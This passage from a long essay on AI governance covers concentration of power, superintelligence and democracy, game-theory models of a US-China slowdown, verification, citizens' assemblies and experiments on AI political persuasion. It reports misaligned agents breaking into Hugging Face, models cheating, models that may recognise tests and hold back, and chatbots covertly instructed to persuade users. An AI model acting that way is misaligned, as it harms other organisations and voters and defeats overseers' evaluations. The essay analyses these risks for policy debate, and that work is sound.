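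He argues that guardrails would be little help because Corporation X could still use its technology however it wanted. This is right about owners, but guardrails do help prevent misuse by customers. A company can train its model to refuse when a stranger asks for help with a poison, and the refusal will often work. But the same company can train another copy that doesn't refuse.

Acemoglu's thought experiment assumes that AI systems are obedient, and in 2024 he thought it "highly unlikely" that developers were on the path to AGI. He therefore makes a stronger case that obedient AI is dangerous than that the problem of disobedient AI can wait. He also assumes that Corporation X can do as it likes, whereas companies today can be constrained by courts, regulators and their own staff.

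AI could weaken the last of these checks. An executive who wants to rig an election today needs many people, such as programmers, accountants and lawyers. Some will refuse, and one may tell the press. If AI can do their jobs, the executive needs far fewer accomplices, and the more obedient the AI is, the less likely it is to refuse. So technical alignment takes away an unplanned protection that societies rely on.

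Acemoglu concludes that societies need much stronger institutions to restrain technology companies, and stronger democratic action to hold governments with AI to account. He calls this challenge "quite separate and distinct" from aligning AI with human objectives. His later column, *World must carefully consider AI's purpose*, lists measures such as antitrust action against the dominant platforms and rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

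Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson had made a broader version of the complaint in *AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 editorial in *Science*. They called the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety inadequate and asked for a sociotechnical approach, which studies AI systems together with the people and institutions around them.

Well-meaning leaders who thought their company's AI could cure a disease would find it hard to wait until the public had decided what to do with it. *Alignment is not enough* describes an invented company, Onus, that announces an aligned AGI. The leaders first ask it for treatments for the hundred deadliest diseases. It succeeds, but health systems are slow to use the treatments, so the leaders have it plan reforms and persuade officials to accept them, with a few minor threats. Then they decide that inequality is the real cause of bad health, and help a friendly candidate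 into office. Each step looks kind, but by the end they have remade much of the world without anyone's permission. This is only a story, but it doesn't depend on the leaders having bad intentions.

The essay also considers asking the AGI itself to design a fair handover, but many people would distrust a plan from Onus's own machine. Meanwhile, the company would have to stop governments from seizing the system, which probably means force or the threat of it. The essay tentatively proposes a council of states instead, each holding part of a secret key, so that the AGI runs only when all of them agree. The council would approve cancer research but probably not most military uses. This would prevent a lot of misuse, but it would also give unelected governments a veto. The essay recommends planning such a body before the AGI exists, because Onus might be only a few months ahead of its rivals.

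### The end of the balance of power

Michael Dickens (2026) goes further in *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*. He argues that liberal democracy depends on a balance of power in which individual bad actors can't do too much damage, and that even an aligned artificial superintelligence (ASI) would end that balance by default. He imagines that DARPA, a US military research agency, builds the first ASI and the head of the project decides to seize power. The ASI could defeat any soldiers the president sent to capture the data centres, and DARPA could refuse an order from Congress to hand over control, so democracy would survive only "by the grace of whoever controls ASI".

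The argument assumes that a superintelligence could beat any army. Dickens takes this assumption from Yudkowsky and Soares, who use it to argue that a misaligned system could defeat humanity, and he points out that the same reasoning applies to an obedient one. Safety-first people can't easily dismiss him, because anyone who thinks a rogue superintelligence would defeat all the world's governments should expect an obedient one to do the same for its owner.

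One commenter was less worried, arguing that DARPA's culture isn't like that, that officials would step in before the project finished, and that Oppenheimer didn't use the atomic bomb to take over the country. Dickens answered that DARPA was only a stand-in for whoever succeeded first. The commenter replied that most organisations with a realistic chance would behave similarly, citing Anthropic, which used its models to help fix software vulnerabilities when it could have exploited them.

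These are fair points about the character of the people involved, and they lower the odds of a coup, but they are a weaker answer to the claim that democracy would then *depend* on character. Oppenheimer would have needed a great many soldiers to use the bomb, whereas the head of Dickens's project might need almost nobody. The same commenter, who isn't American, also objected to the happy ending. If DARPA loyally hands its superintelligence to the US government, more than 95% of the world's people still have no democratic control over what happens next.

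Dickens sees two possible solutions. One is to develop AI slowly and distribute it widely at every step, though he thinks wide distribution is probably not worth the added risk of misuse. The other is to build a superintelligence that protects liberal democracy and refuses any order to violate people's civil liberties. Laws might require developers to train it that way, in public and under audit, before they have enough power to resist oversight.

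This second route is hard to reconcile with technical safety. If a system refuses every order to end democracy, its makers can't correct it on that point. If they define democracy badly, they and everyone else are stuck with that definition. One reader suggested first building a correctable research AI and ordering it to design the protective one. Another replied that this only shifts the problem, and that people would have to trust the research AI too. Engineers may have to choose how much disobedience to build in, and it is hard to see why they should make that choice alone.

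Dickens is more concerned about tyranny than about the absence of votes. He says voting matters much less to him than property rights and individual liberties, and that he would welcome replacing democracy if someone found a truly good system of government. His argument therefore supports limits on power more directly than it supports democratic control.

Carvalho (2025) describes a future in which human-level AGI radically concentrates the global economy and breaks democratic institutions, but he calls it a tail risk and also allows for a superabundant world with unprecedented freedom. Much depends on how fast AI develops. In ECPS's *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Tom Davidson puts the chance of an "intelligence explosion" within five years at about 50%. Such an explosion would compress decades of technological development into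 a few years. If that happens, most of the change could be over before a parliament that needs three years to pass a law has responded.

### Does alignment work make the danger worse?

In one of Nielsen's scenarios, a member of a doomsday cult asks a superintelligence for a virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as Ebola. An aligned system might refuse, but armies, open-source groups and people who want an uncensored source of truth will build systems with different limits, and limits are often cheap to remove. Nielsen cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who spent a few hundred dollars retraining an open model to be far more helpful with pandemic agents.

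Nielsen gives reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example of alignment work that brings such systems closer. People rate a model's answers, and developers train it towards the answers people prefer. Paul Christiano developed the method as alignment research. It made ChatGPT much more polite than earlier chatbots, which helped make it one of the fastest-adopted consumer products in history and set off an intense race. Nielsen calls this kind of work *market-supplied safety*, because companies will pay for it anyway to get a product that customers accept. He thinks it is useful but not enough on its own. Nobody makes much money by keeping recipes for new weapons from spreading, so he thinks an extra researcher should nearly always work on problems like that.

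Byrnes objected to this too, arguing that if the world is heading for a singleton, a single superintelligence that dominates everything, then alignment is surely the goal. Nielsen replied that alignment is still one goal among several and that the market will probably supply plenty of it. He suspects that alignment work has brought a singleton closer in time but made one less likely overall, and he admits that the issue is "genuinely very complicated".

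The events of 2026 count both for and against Nielsen's argument. Nielsen is probably too confident that the market will supply enough safety, since OpenAI needed to pause training twice. But employees at OpenAI and Anthropic have described internal models that they think are too unsafe to release, and making those models safer would also remove the main reason for keeping them off the market.

### A small model of priority

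A simple calculation helps to show where these people disagree. Assume that people build superintelligence, and that things go well only if someone controls it and then uses it well:

*chance of a good outcome = chance of control × chance of good use, given control*

If both chances are 0.5, the chance of a good outcome is 0.25. Raising either one to 0.8 increases it to 0.40. Both are necessary, since the chance of a good outcome is zero if either one is zero, but neither takes priority over the other.

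Which factor to improve first depends on the starting numbers. A pessimist about engineering might put control at 0.1 and good use at 0.8, which gives 0.08. Adding 0.1 to control doubles the result to 0.16, while adding 0.1 to good use raises it only to 0.09. Someone who puts control at 0.9 and good use at 0.3 starts at 0.27 and should favor good use, because an extra 0.1 there raises the result to 0.36, compared with 0.30 for control. Byrnes and Casper could share this model and still give opposite advice, because Casper thinks engineers are probably good enough at alignment already and Byrnes thinks they are nowhere near good enough.

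Which of the two to improve also depends on cost. Suppose control stands at 0.2 and good use at 0.6, so their product is 0.12. If a million pounds would raise either control to 0.25 or good use to 0.8, spending it on good use would give a slightly better result (0.16 against 0.15), even though control is the weaker of the two.

The model leaves out Byrnes's first option, never building superintelligence. If there is a one-in-five chance that nobody builds it, and that counts as a good outcome, the chance of a good outcome rises from 0.25 to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25, or 0.40. Raising either factor alone to 0.8 would have the same effect.

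A worse problem is that the calculation treats the two factors as if people could change one and leave the other alone. Most of the arguments above deny this:

| What happens | Control | Good use, given control | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Better control, with no effect on use | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Better control makes misuse easier | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
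| Better control helps people cooperate | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

If Casper and Nielsen are right that alignment speeds up the race and makes misuse more dangerous, a large technical success could leave the world slightly worse off. With control at 0.8, this happens whenever good use falls below about 0.31. If smarter systems solve coordination problems, as one commenter expects, the same success is worth much more than it first appears. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. The answer probably depends on the kind of technical work, since detecting escapes increases sales less than making a chatbot more obedient.

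Governance can also make control more likely. *Alignment is not enough* points out that an alignment method may work only up to a certain level of capability, and that companies competing for customers have a reason to push their models past it. An agreement that stopped them would raise the chance of control without any new engineering. If it raised the chance of control from 0.5 to 0.6 and the chance of good use to 0.8, the chance of a good outcome would be 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

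## Does technical safety depend on political decisions?

Safety work takes time, and a company in a race has little to spare because competitors can sell their models while it is still testing its own. Technical safety may therefore depend on governance, because engineers may solve it only if governments, or agreements between governments, first give them enough time.

### The calls to slow down

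In September 2026 the head of Anthropic asked for more of that time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) urged the companies that build the most capable AI models to improve them more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI. The other was the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Amodei worried that in six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

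His plan has three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access to its systems, similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. The US and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

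A company can take only the first step alone, and Anthropic committed to it immediately. The second step needs politicians' help. Competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. States would have to take the third step.

Amodei wants time for alignment research, not a halt to training. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world. Studying their alignment risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes even one or two extra years now could greatly reduce the danger. If he is right, a political decision to slow down helps much more at some stages of the technology than at others, and it helps little at any stage if companies spend the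 time on new products.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed within hours and made the same promise about evaluators. Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right." Many of their staff had already gone further in late July, when more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (Tang, 2026) reports that the letter called on the US government to support international cooperation on the pace at which AI upgrades itself.

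In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Amodei's company was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. He asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. A leading company may well benefit if everyone slows down together. That is a good reason not to let Amodei set the terms, though it doesn't show that he is wrong about the danger.

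Amodei also thinks competition can make companies safer, which he calls a "race to the top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If this effect were strong enough, technical safety might need little help from politics. But the effect is probably strongest for practices that are cheap and easy for recruits to see. Outsiders would have a harder time seeing how many months of testing a company skipped. Amodei himself wanted legislation by November, including "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

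President Trump answered calls for a slowdown by saying "whoever wins AI, wins", as quoted by Hendrix (2026) in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on superintelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, but Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that it is voluntary.

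### Why the chief executives can't end the race

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang argue that the AI race would continue even if every chief executive sincerely wanted to slow down. American companies race each other inside a larger race between the US and China, and each government fears that holding back first will give the other a strategic advantage.

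The race between the United States and China also shields the race between AI companies from regulation. Landemore and Tang say that "If we slow down, China wins" is the main argument that American companies and officials use against binding regulation. If the two states stopped racing, companies would lose their best excuse for resisting rules at home. A promise between Amodei and Altman would not remove that excuse.

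Landemore and Tang think that both races look more like a *stag hunt* than a *prisoner's dilemma*, as people often describe them. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by racing whatever the other side does. In a stag hunt, which comes from a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, hunters can bring down a stag only if all of them hold their posts. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the stag escapes and the others go hungry. Every hunter would rather have the stag and settles for a hare only after losing faith in the others. Here the stag is a slowdown long enough to make AI safe, and the hare is the lead that one company or country can take by racing on alone.

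### The stag hunt in numbers

Some invented numbers show how much faith the hunters need. Suppose that two equally powerful countries each decide once whether to pace or race, without seeing what the other decides. One country's payoffs are:

| Its choice | If its rival paces | If its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 3 |

If the country thinks its rival will pace with probability *p*, then pacing is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3. Pacing is better only if *p* is above 75%. A government that puts the chance at 70% will race, because it expects 2.8 from pacing and 3 from racing. Both countries would much rather get 4, but they may end up with 3.

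Now suppose that a country gets 5 for racing while its rival paces. It then does better by racing whether the rival paces (5 rather than 4) or races (3 rather than 0), which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Reassurance no longer helps, because a country that is sure its rival will pace still gains by racing.

Safety engineering can change one game into the other. Suppose a lone racer wins 8 if it can control the system it builds and 0 if it can't, and let *q* be the probability of control. Racing against a pacing rival is then worth 8*q* on average, which is more than the 4 a country gets when both pace if *q* is above 0.5. When *q* is below 0.5, a country should still pace if it trusts its rival enough. If *p* is the probability that the rival paces, pacing is better when 4*p* > 8*qp* + 3(1 − *p*), or *p* > 3 / (7 − 8*q*), so the country needs more trust as *q* rises.

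| Chance that a lone racer controls its system (*q*) | Average payoff for racing alone | Confidence in the rival needed before pacing pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 60% |
| 0.375 | 3 | 75% |
| 0.45 | 3.6 | about 88% |
| 0.625 | 5 | no level is enough |

Progress in alignment can therefore weaken the motive to slow down. At *q* = 0.25, racing alone is so likely to go wrong that the countries need only moderate trust to slow down, but at *q* = 0.625 they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

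This doesn't make alignment progress bad, since that progress also makes a race less likely to end in disaster. The problem is that a lone racer gets the whole prize while everyone shares the danger. At *q* = 0.6, the racer's expected payoff is 4.8 and its rival's is 0, whereas the two would have had a combined 8 if both had paced. Racing also carries a 40% chance that nobody controls the system.

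The model is only an illustration. In it, the countries are equal, choose once, and agree on the payoffs and on *q*. Mutual racing is always worth 3, however safe the systems are. Losing control is no worse than being the only one to pace, which is surely too mild. If losing control were worth −8 instead of 0, racing against a pacing rival would be the better choice only when *q* is above 0.75. Better alignment might also make a joint slowdown more valuable. If joint pacing were worth 5 and losing control were still worth 0, racing against a pacing rival would be the better choice only when *q* is above 0.625.

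The assumption that matters most in practice is that everybody knows *q*. Nobody does, so a government would have to act on its own guess or on what its companies told it. If it thinks *q* is 0.6 and the truth is 0.3, it expects 4.8 from racing alone but gets 2.4 on average. An overconfident engineer could do a lot of damage just by giving the government too high an estimate.

### Which game are Washington and Beijing playing?

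Nobody can look up the real payoffs, so people disagree about them. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the US and China. Trump's remark about winning suggests that he sees a much bigger payoff in winning alone. If he believes that, he is in a prisoner's dilemma even if theorists disagree, because a country acts on the payoffs its leaders believe in.

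The payoffs may also differ between the two sides. Amodei wants the US to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls, and he says companies could control the pace of frontier AI development without giving up America's lead. Chinese officials might see this as a request to slow down while staying behind. In the model, a country that values joint pacing at less than 3 will always race, even if it trusts its rival completely. Any deal would therefore need to offer China something it wants, as well as evidence that the US is keeping its word.

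Agreement is still possible in a prisoner's dilemma, because countries can change their behaviour when they catch each other cheating. Suppose the payoffs repeat every year, racing alone earns 5, and each country paces until it catches the other racing. A country that cheats gets 5 in the first year and 3 a year once its rival starts racing too, for a total of 11 after three years, compared with 12 if it had kept pacing. However, this requires that the rival notice the cheating within a year and that a one-year lead not be decisive, which it might be if AI can improve itself fast enough. Countries would also be tempted to cheat again if both knew which year would be the last.

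Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, thinks the two countries could make a pact without trust. It would contain shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, so that each side could be confident enough that the other was constrained. They have made a small start. In November, Amodei welcomed the White House's steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline lets one country warn the other about an accident, but neither can use it to find out whether the other is secretly racing.

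### What governance needs from engineers

A country has to detect cheating before it can respond, so somebody has to measure what AI developers are doing. This is mostly a job for engineers.

*Evaluations* are tests of what a system can do and how it behaves. A government might forbid a company to train a more capable model until outsiders have tested whether the current one can break into computers. If the model breaks into a supposedly secure network, evaluators know it has that ability, but it may still have the ability if it fails, because they may have asked in the wrong way or the model may have recognised the test and held back. Evaluations therefore provide better support for a rule that slows a company down after a bad result than for one that declares a model safe after a good result.

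*Reporting of computing power* gives a rough idea of who is building what. Developers train large models on thousands of chips, and anyone who knows how many chips ran and for how long can estimate the total number of operations. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second, and are busy 40% of the time, perform about 3 × 10^25 operations in ninety days. That is above the European Union's 10^25 threshold for extra duties, set in its 2024 AI Act. An inspector can compare a company's report with its chip purchases and electricity bills.

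But the total doesn't show what the chips were used for. A fixed threshold also catches less as engineers learn to get more from each operation, and it could miss AI that improves other AI through many small experiments, which is one of the things Amodei most wants to slow down.

Verification has to make such measurements believable to a rival. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the bank supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's staff, and names METR, which tests AI models, as one possible evaluator. Tang's account of the July attack suggests why such access is useful. OpenAI admitted in its report afterwards that its models had cheated before, but the problem came to light only when they harmed another company. An evaluator inside OpenAI might have noticed the problem earlier.

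How much a clean report should reassure a rival depends on how often the inspector would catch a violation. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 60% chance that Beijing is pacing, which is below the 75% needed in the first version of the game. An inspector then reports no violations.

- If the inspector would catch a violation nine times in ten, and never raises a false alarm, Washington's confidence should rise to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1), or about 94%.
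- If the inspector would miss half of all violations, confidence rises only to 75%, which is just short of enough.
- If the inspector would miss four violations in five, it rises to about 65%, and Washington still races.

This is why Landemore and Tang aren't satisfied with the September pledges. The companies would hire the evaluators and set the risk thresholds those evaluators apply. Even if the evaluators do excellent work, a rival government has little way of knowing that and will probably assume they miss a lot.

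None of these tools requires solving alignment, just as arms inspectors can count missiles without knowing how to stop one in flight. In the model's terms, good verification raises *p* without raising *q*, so each side becomes more confident in its rival but doesn't find racing alone any more attractive.

Measurement also makes it possible to slow down some kinds of AI and not others. In SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), Tang compares AI tools to means of transport, from bicycles to rockets. Tang counts translation among the bicycles and thinks it should keep accelerating. Tang would move the computing power that companies plan to use for systems stranger than rockets to uses known to be safe. Amodei would instead have companies keep building the rockets, with longer pauses for checks. Tang's proposal would be harder to verify, because inspectors would need to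 know what the chips were doing as well as how many there were.

### A witness with no army

Landemore and Tang think that the players in a stag hunt need assurance, which takes verification and a witness all parties find credible. They propose a global *citizens' assembly*, a group of people chosen by lot to reflect humanity's diversity, who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. It would be independent of frontier developers and national governments. It would set the pace of frontier AI on behalf of the people who have to live with the results, and give rivals a judgement that neither had paid for. A month earlier, Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* had proposed a worldwide consultation ending in such an assembly.

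Members of a citizens' assembly, chosen by lot, couldn't inspect a data centre themselves, so they would need evaluators to do it. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests a sensible division of work, in which assemblies decide questions about values, acceptable risk and whether institutions acted legitimately, and others handle technical diagnosis. For instance, an assembly could decide what chance of an escape is tolerable before a company trains a more capable model, and evaluators could estimate whether the company is below that limit. For emergencies, when there may be no time to deliberate, the post suggests that an assembly could meet in advance to set limits on what officials may do.

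If an assembly set the limit, companies would no longer choose their own thresholds, which would fix one of the two faults in the September pledges. It would do less about the other, because Beijing might accept the limit as fair and still doubt that American companies were obeying it. To be convinced, Beijing would want inspectors it had helped to choose.

One objection is that a global assembly has no power over the US or Chinese government. It can't fine a company, cut off chip supplies or imprison anyone, and either government could ignore it. The permanent Global Citizens' Assembly shows how far such a body may be from the centres of power. In *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, Patel and Wilson (2025) write that it launched in New York in September 2024 with backing from Brazil, Ireland and Vanuatu, among others, and planned to begin deliberating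 on AI in early 2026. Even Patel and Wilson, who both help to run the assembly, complain that most experiments in public deliberation on AI have lacked a strategy for dealing with those who hold power.

Landemore and Tang, who see the situation as a stag hunt, reply that the way out is "not coercion but an assurance mechanism", so nobody needs to place frontier AI under a single world power. If both governments already prefer a joint slowdown, each needs a reason to believe that the other will slow down too, rather than an assembly to force them both.

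That reply is good if the race is a stag hunt, but much weaker otherwise. In a prisoner's dilemma, each government would race even if a credible witness confirmed that its rival was holding back. Cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma requires a threat of retaliation as well as a witness, and only states can carry out that threat. Rising confidence in alignment could make the real race more like a prisoner's dilemma, so an assembly that might have worked when everyone was frightened could fail after a few reassuring years.

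An assembly could still influence policy even without the power to give orders. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) describes one design in which an independent assembly, alongside self-organised community assemblies, would publish consensus reports and try to start a "cultural wave" that shapes policy. A president would find the assembly harder to ignore if voters agreed with it, and the US public might be receptive. Hendrix compares five differently worded national polls from 2026, in which between 55% and 77% of adults thought that AI was moving too fast or should slow down.

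Voters can't remove the government in Beijing, so public pressure would probably affect Washington more than Beijing. If the assembly persuaded only Washington, the US would hold back while China raced ahead. American officials would see that risk and resist. To address this, the assembly could recommend that each country promise to keep to the agreed pace for as long as inspectors whom both accept confirm that the other is doing so. Citizens could draft the promise and campaign for it, but the two governments would still have to sign it and let the inspectors in.

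## How does AI change the way societies make decisions?

Two governments are more likely to sign such a promise if their citizens want it and can make trouble for leaders who refuse. AI may affect both conditions, even if it is not superintelligent and follows its owner's instructions. It can change what people believe and how they organise, and it can make governments and companies less dependent on them.

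### What people believe

Researchers have measured the effect on beliefs more thoroughly than the other two. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a language model told to argue for one side, then rated the statement again. The experiments covered 19 models and 707 issues, and conversations averaged nine minutes. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people by nearly 12 points compared with a control group. An earlier version was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word written message, and between 36% and 42% of its effect remained a month later.

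In these experiments, tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point to the AI's persuasive effect. Telling the model to use facts and evidence worked much better, raising the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, with a tenfold increase in computing power adding about 1.6 points, but special training could add more. The researchers trained one model to predict which replies would change people's minds, then used it to choose among the replies of a much smaller model. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o. Rules that cover only frontier developers would therefore miss some persuasive models.

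The more persuasive systems were also less accurate. For the newest GPT-4o in the study, 78% of claims were accurate under other instructions, but only 62% were when it was told to use information. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people who initially disagreed by 26.5 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. When they told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. The falsehoods look like a by-product of making so many claims, so a company could perhaps reduce them without losing much persuasive power, though it would need a reason to do so.

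In experiments published in *Nature*, Hause Lin and colleagues had 2,306 Americans chat with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 US presidential election. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that support moved by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale and that about a third of the effect lasted a month. They put the usual effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point of the vote. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because a person's support for a candidate can rise by three points without changing their vote. In a Massachusetts experiment on legalising psychedelic drugs, the effects reached double digits, perhaps because fewer people had settled views on the issue.

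Lin's team ran similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, although the researchers had told every model to stick to facts. AI could therefore make more inaccurate claims on behalf of one party than its rival without anyone intending it.

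### Debaters, petitions and advertisements

AI's advantage over human persuaders seems to come mostly from volume. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues, and paid them to prepare. The AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. It wrote almost 300 words per reply with hardly any delay, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When limited to human length and speed, the AI only tied with debaters who had practised against it.

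In the unrestricted conversations, the AI made around 37 checkable claims. Listeners were very poor at noticing false ones. Their sense that a persuader had lied had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A campaign using such conversations to win an election would do best to hold them shortly before the vote.

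A political campaign might gain more by using AI to mobilise its supporters than to convert its opponents. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models urge people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the larger of two experiments, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The effect on behaviour was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, and the versions that changed the most opinions were not the ones that won the most signatures. A study that measures only opinions would miss this mobilisation of supporters.

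Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with political advertising more directly. Models from four leading companies raised support for giving illegal immigrants in-state college tuition by 20 percentage points, while a short video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5. The chatbots were commercial products, and they followed their instructions to persuade in every conversation in that experiment.

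### Does persuasion work outside the laboratory?

In nearly all these experiments, researchers paid people to talk about politics, which campaigns usually can't do. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Simon and Altay (2025) argue that commentators greatly overestimated AI's influence on elections, and that politicians' own willingness to lie mattered much more. Nearly half the world's population had a chance to vote in 2023 and 2024, and the predicted collapse didn't come.

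Simon and Altay give several reasons to expect this to continue. Voters have long-standing loyalties, see far more messages than they can read, and choose whom to trust. Campaigns and interest groups spent more than $15 billion on the 2024 US election cycle, yet the best studies of political advertising find tiny effects. One review of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising have, on average, no effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. These findings are strong evidence against assuming a new tool will transform elections, but weaker evidence about conversations, which earlier campaigns could seldom afford to hold with millions of people.

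A field experiment published in November 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), supports Simon and Altay on the main point. The researchers built a chatbot that 3,160 people used as an ordinary assistant for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally. Others used the normal version and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

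The secret campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions vary), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. For a hypothetical ballot on paying everyone $1,500 a month, that meant a shift of about 1 percentage point from the secret campaign and 21 from the open conversation. The 1-point estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

The main obstacle to secret persuasion was that the chatbot had few opportunities to attempt it. It raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten of the people it was meant to persuade never saw the subject, even after the researchers added features to bring it up. People who encountered more of the arguments weren't more persuaded. Participants also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it, so a company that tried this could lose customers.

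As a rough comparison, if a campaign persuaded one voter in fifty to have the open conversation, and each conversation had the effect measured in the experiment, the vote would move by 0.02 × 21, or about 0.4 points. If the central estimate is right, a company with a chatbot that everybody used might secretly move the vote by about 1 point. Either shift could decide a very close election, but neither is nearly large enough to make a country believe whatever the company likes.

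The experiment doesn't settle what a determined company could do, because Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, on one issue, and kept the persuasion restrained to avoid suspicion. A company could also train a model to be more persuasive, or push many issues in one political direction, although this would give auditors more chances to catch it. A clumsier attempt came in May 2025, when Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball.

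*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which works by deceiving them. On this account, a voter who changes her mind after hearing good evidence has lost nothing, and may vote better. But 37 claims in a quarter of an hour are hard to inspect, and she almost certainly won't check them all, even though she could.

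### How people organise

AI's largest effects on democracy may be outside elections. Lazar and Cuéllar (2025), in *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, point out that imbalances between election campaigns tend to correct themselves, because each side copies any tool that helped the other in the last election. They are more concerned with how citizens take part in public decisions and what freedoms they have, which can get better or worse without any change in who wins.

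Lazar and Cuéllar write about *AI agents*, systems that carry out long sequences of actions towards a goal and change their plans as they learn more. A language model can't do this alone, so developers connect it to software that gives it information, helps it remember and plan, and lets it act, for example by using a web browser. They consider agents that perform particular tasks at an expert level but still need people to set those tasks. Such agents were often unreliable when Lazar and Cuéllar were writing, but they have become much more capable since.

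AI agents could make it much easier to take part in politics. Suppose a council invites comments on a plan to close a library. A night-shift worker who would never have read the 90-page proposal could ask an agent to find the parts about her neighbourhood and help her write an objection. The agent would help her even more if she spoke little English.

But officials also learn from the effort people put in. Lazar and Cuéllar note that participation lets people send "costly signals" of commitment to a shared enterprise. If 400 residents each spend an evening writing to the council, the councillors learn that many people care a lot. If an agent can write the letter in a minute, the councillors learn much less from 400 letters, and they can't easily tell the night-shift worker from somebody who clicked a button. Councils may respond by giving more weight to people who turn up in person, which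 the night-shift worker can't do because she is at work.

Audrey Tang criticizes voting as a low-bandwidth technology, meaning that it carries very little information from citizens to the state. A choice among eight candidates contains at most three bits, since 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and a voter may make it only once every four years. The vote can't show that she likes a candidate's housing policy, hates the transport policy and would change her mind about both if rents fell. AI could help governments take in fuller answers from many more people, which is the aim of tools that mediate group discussion.

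Paper ballots convey little about what voters think, but this makes them easier to verify. Officials can count the crosses and check that each voter gets only one ballot. A system that accepts thousands of written opinions conveys more, which makes forgery more rewarding, and it has to establish that people wrote those opinions or at least hold them.

### Swarms and false agreement

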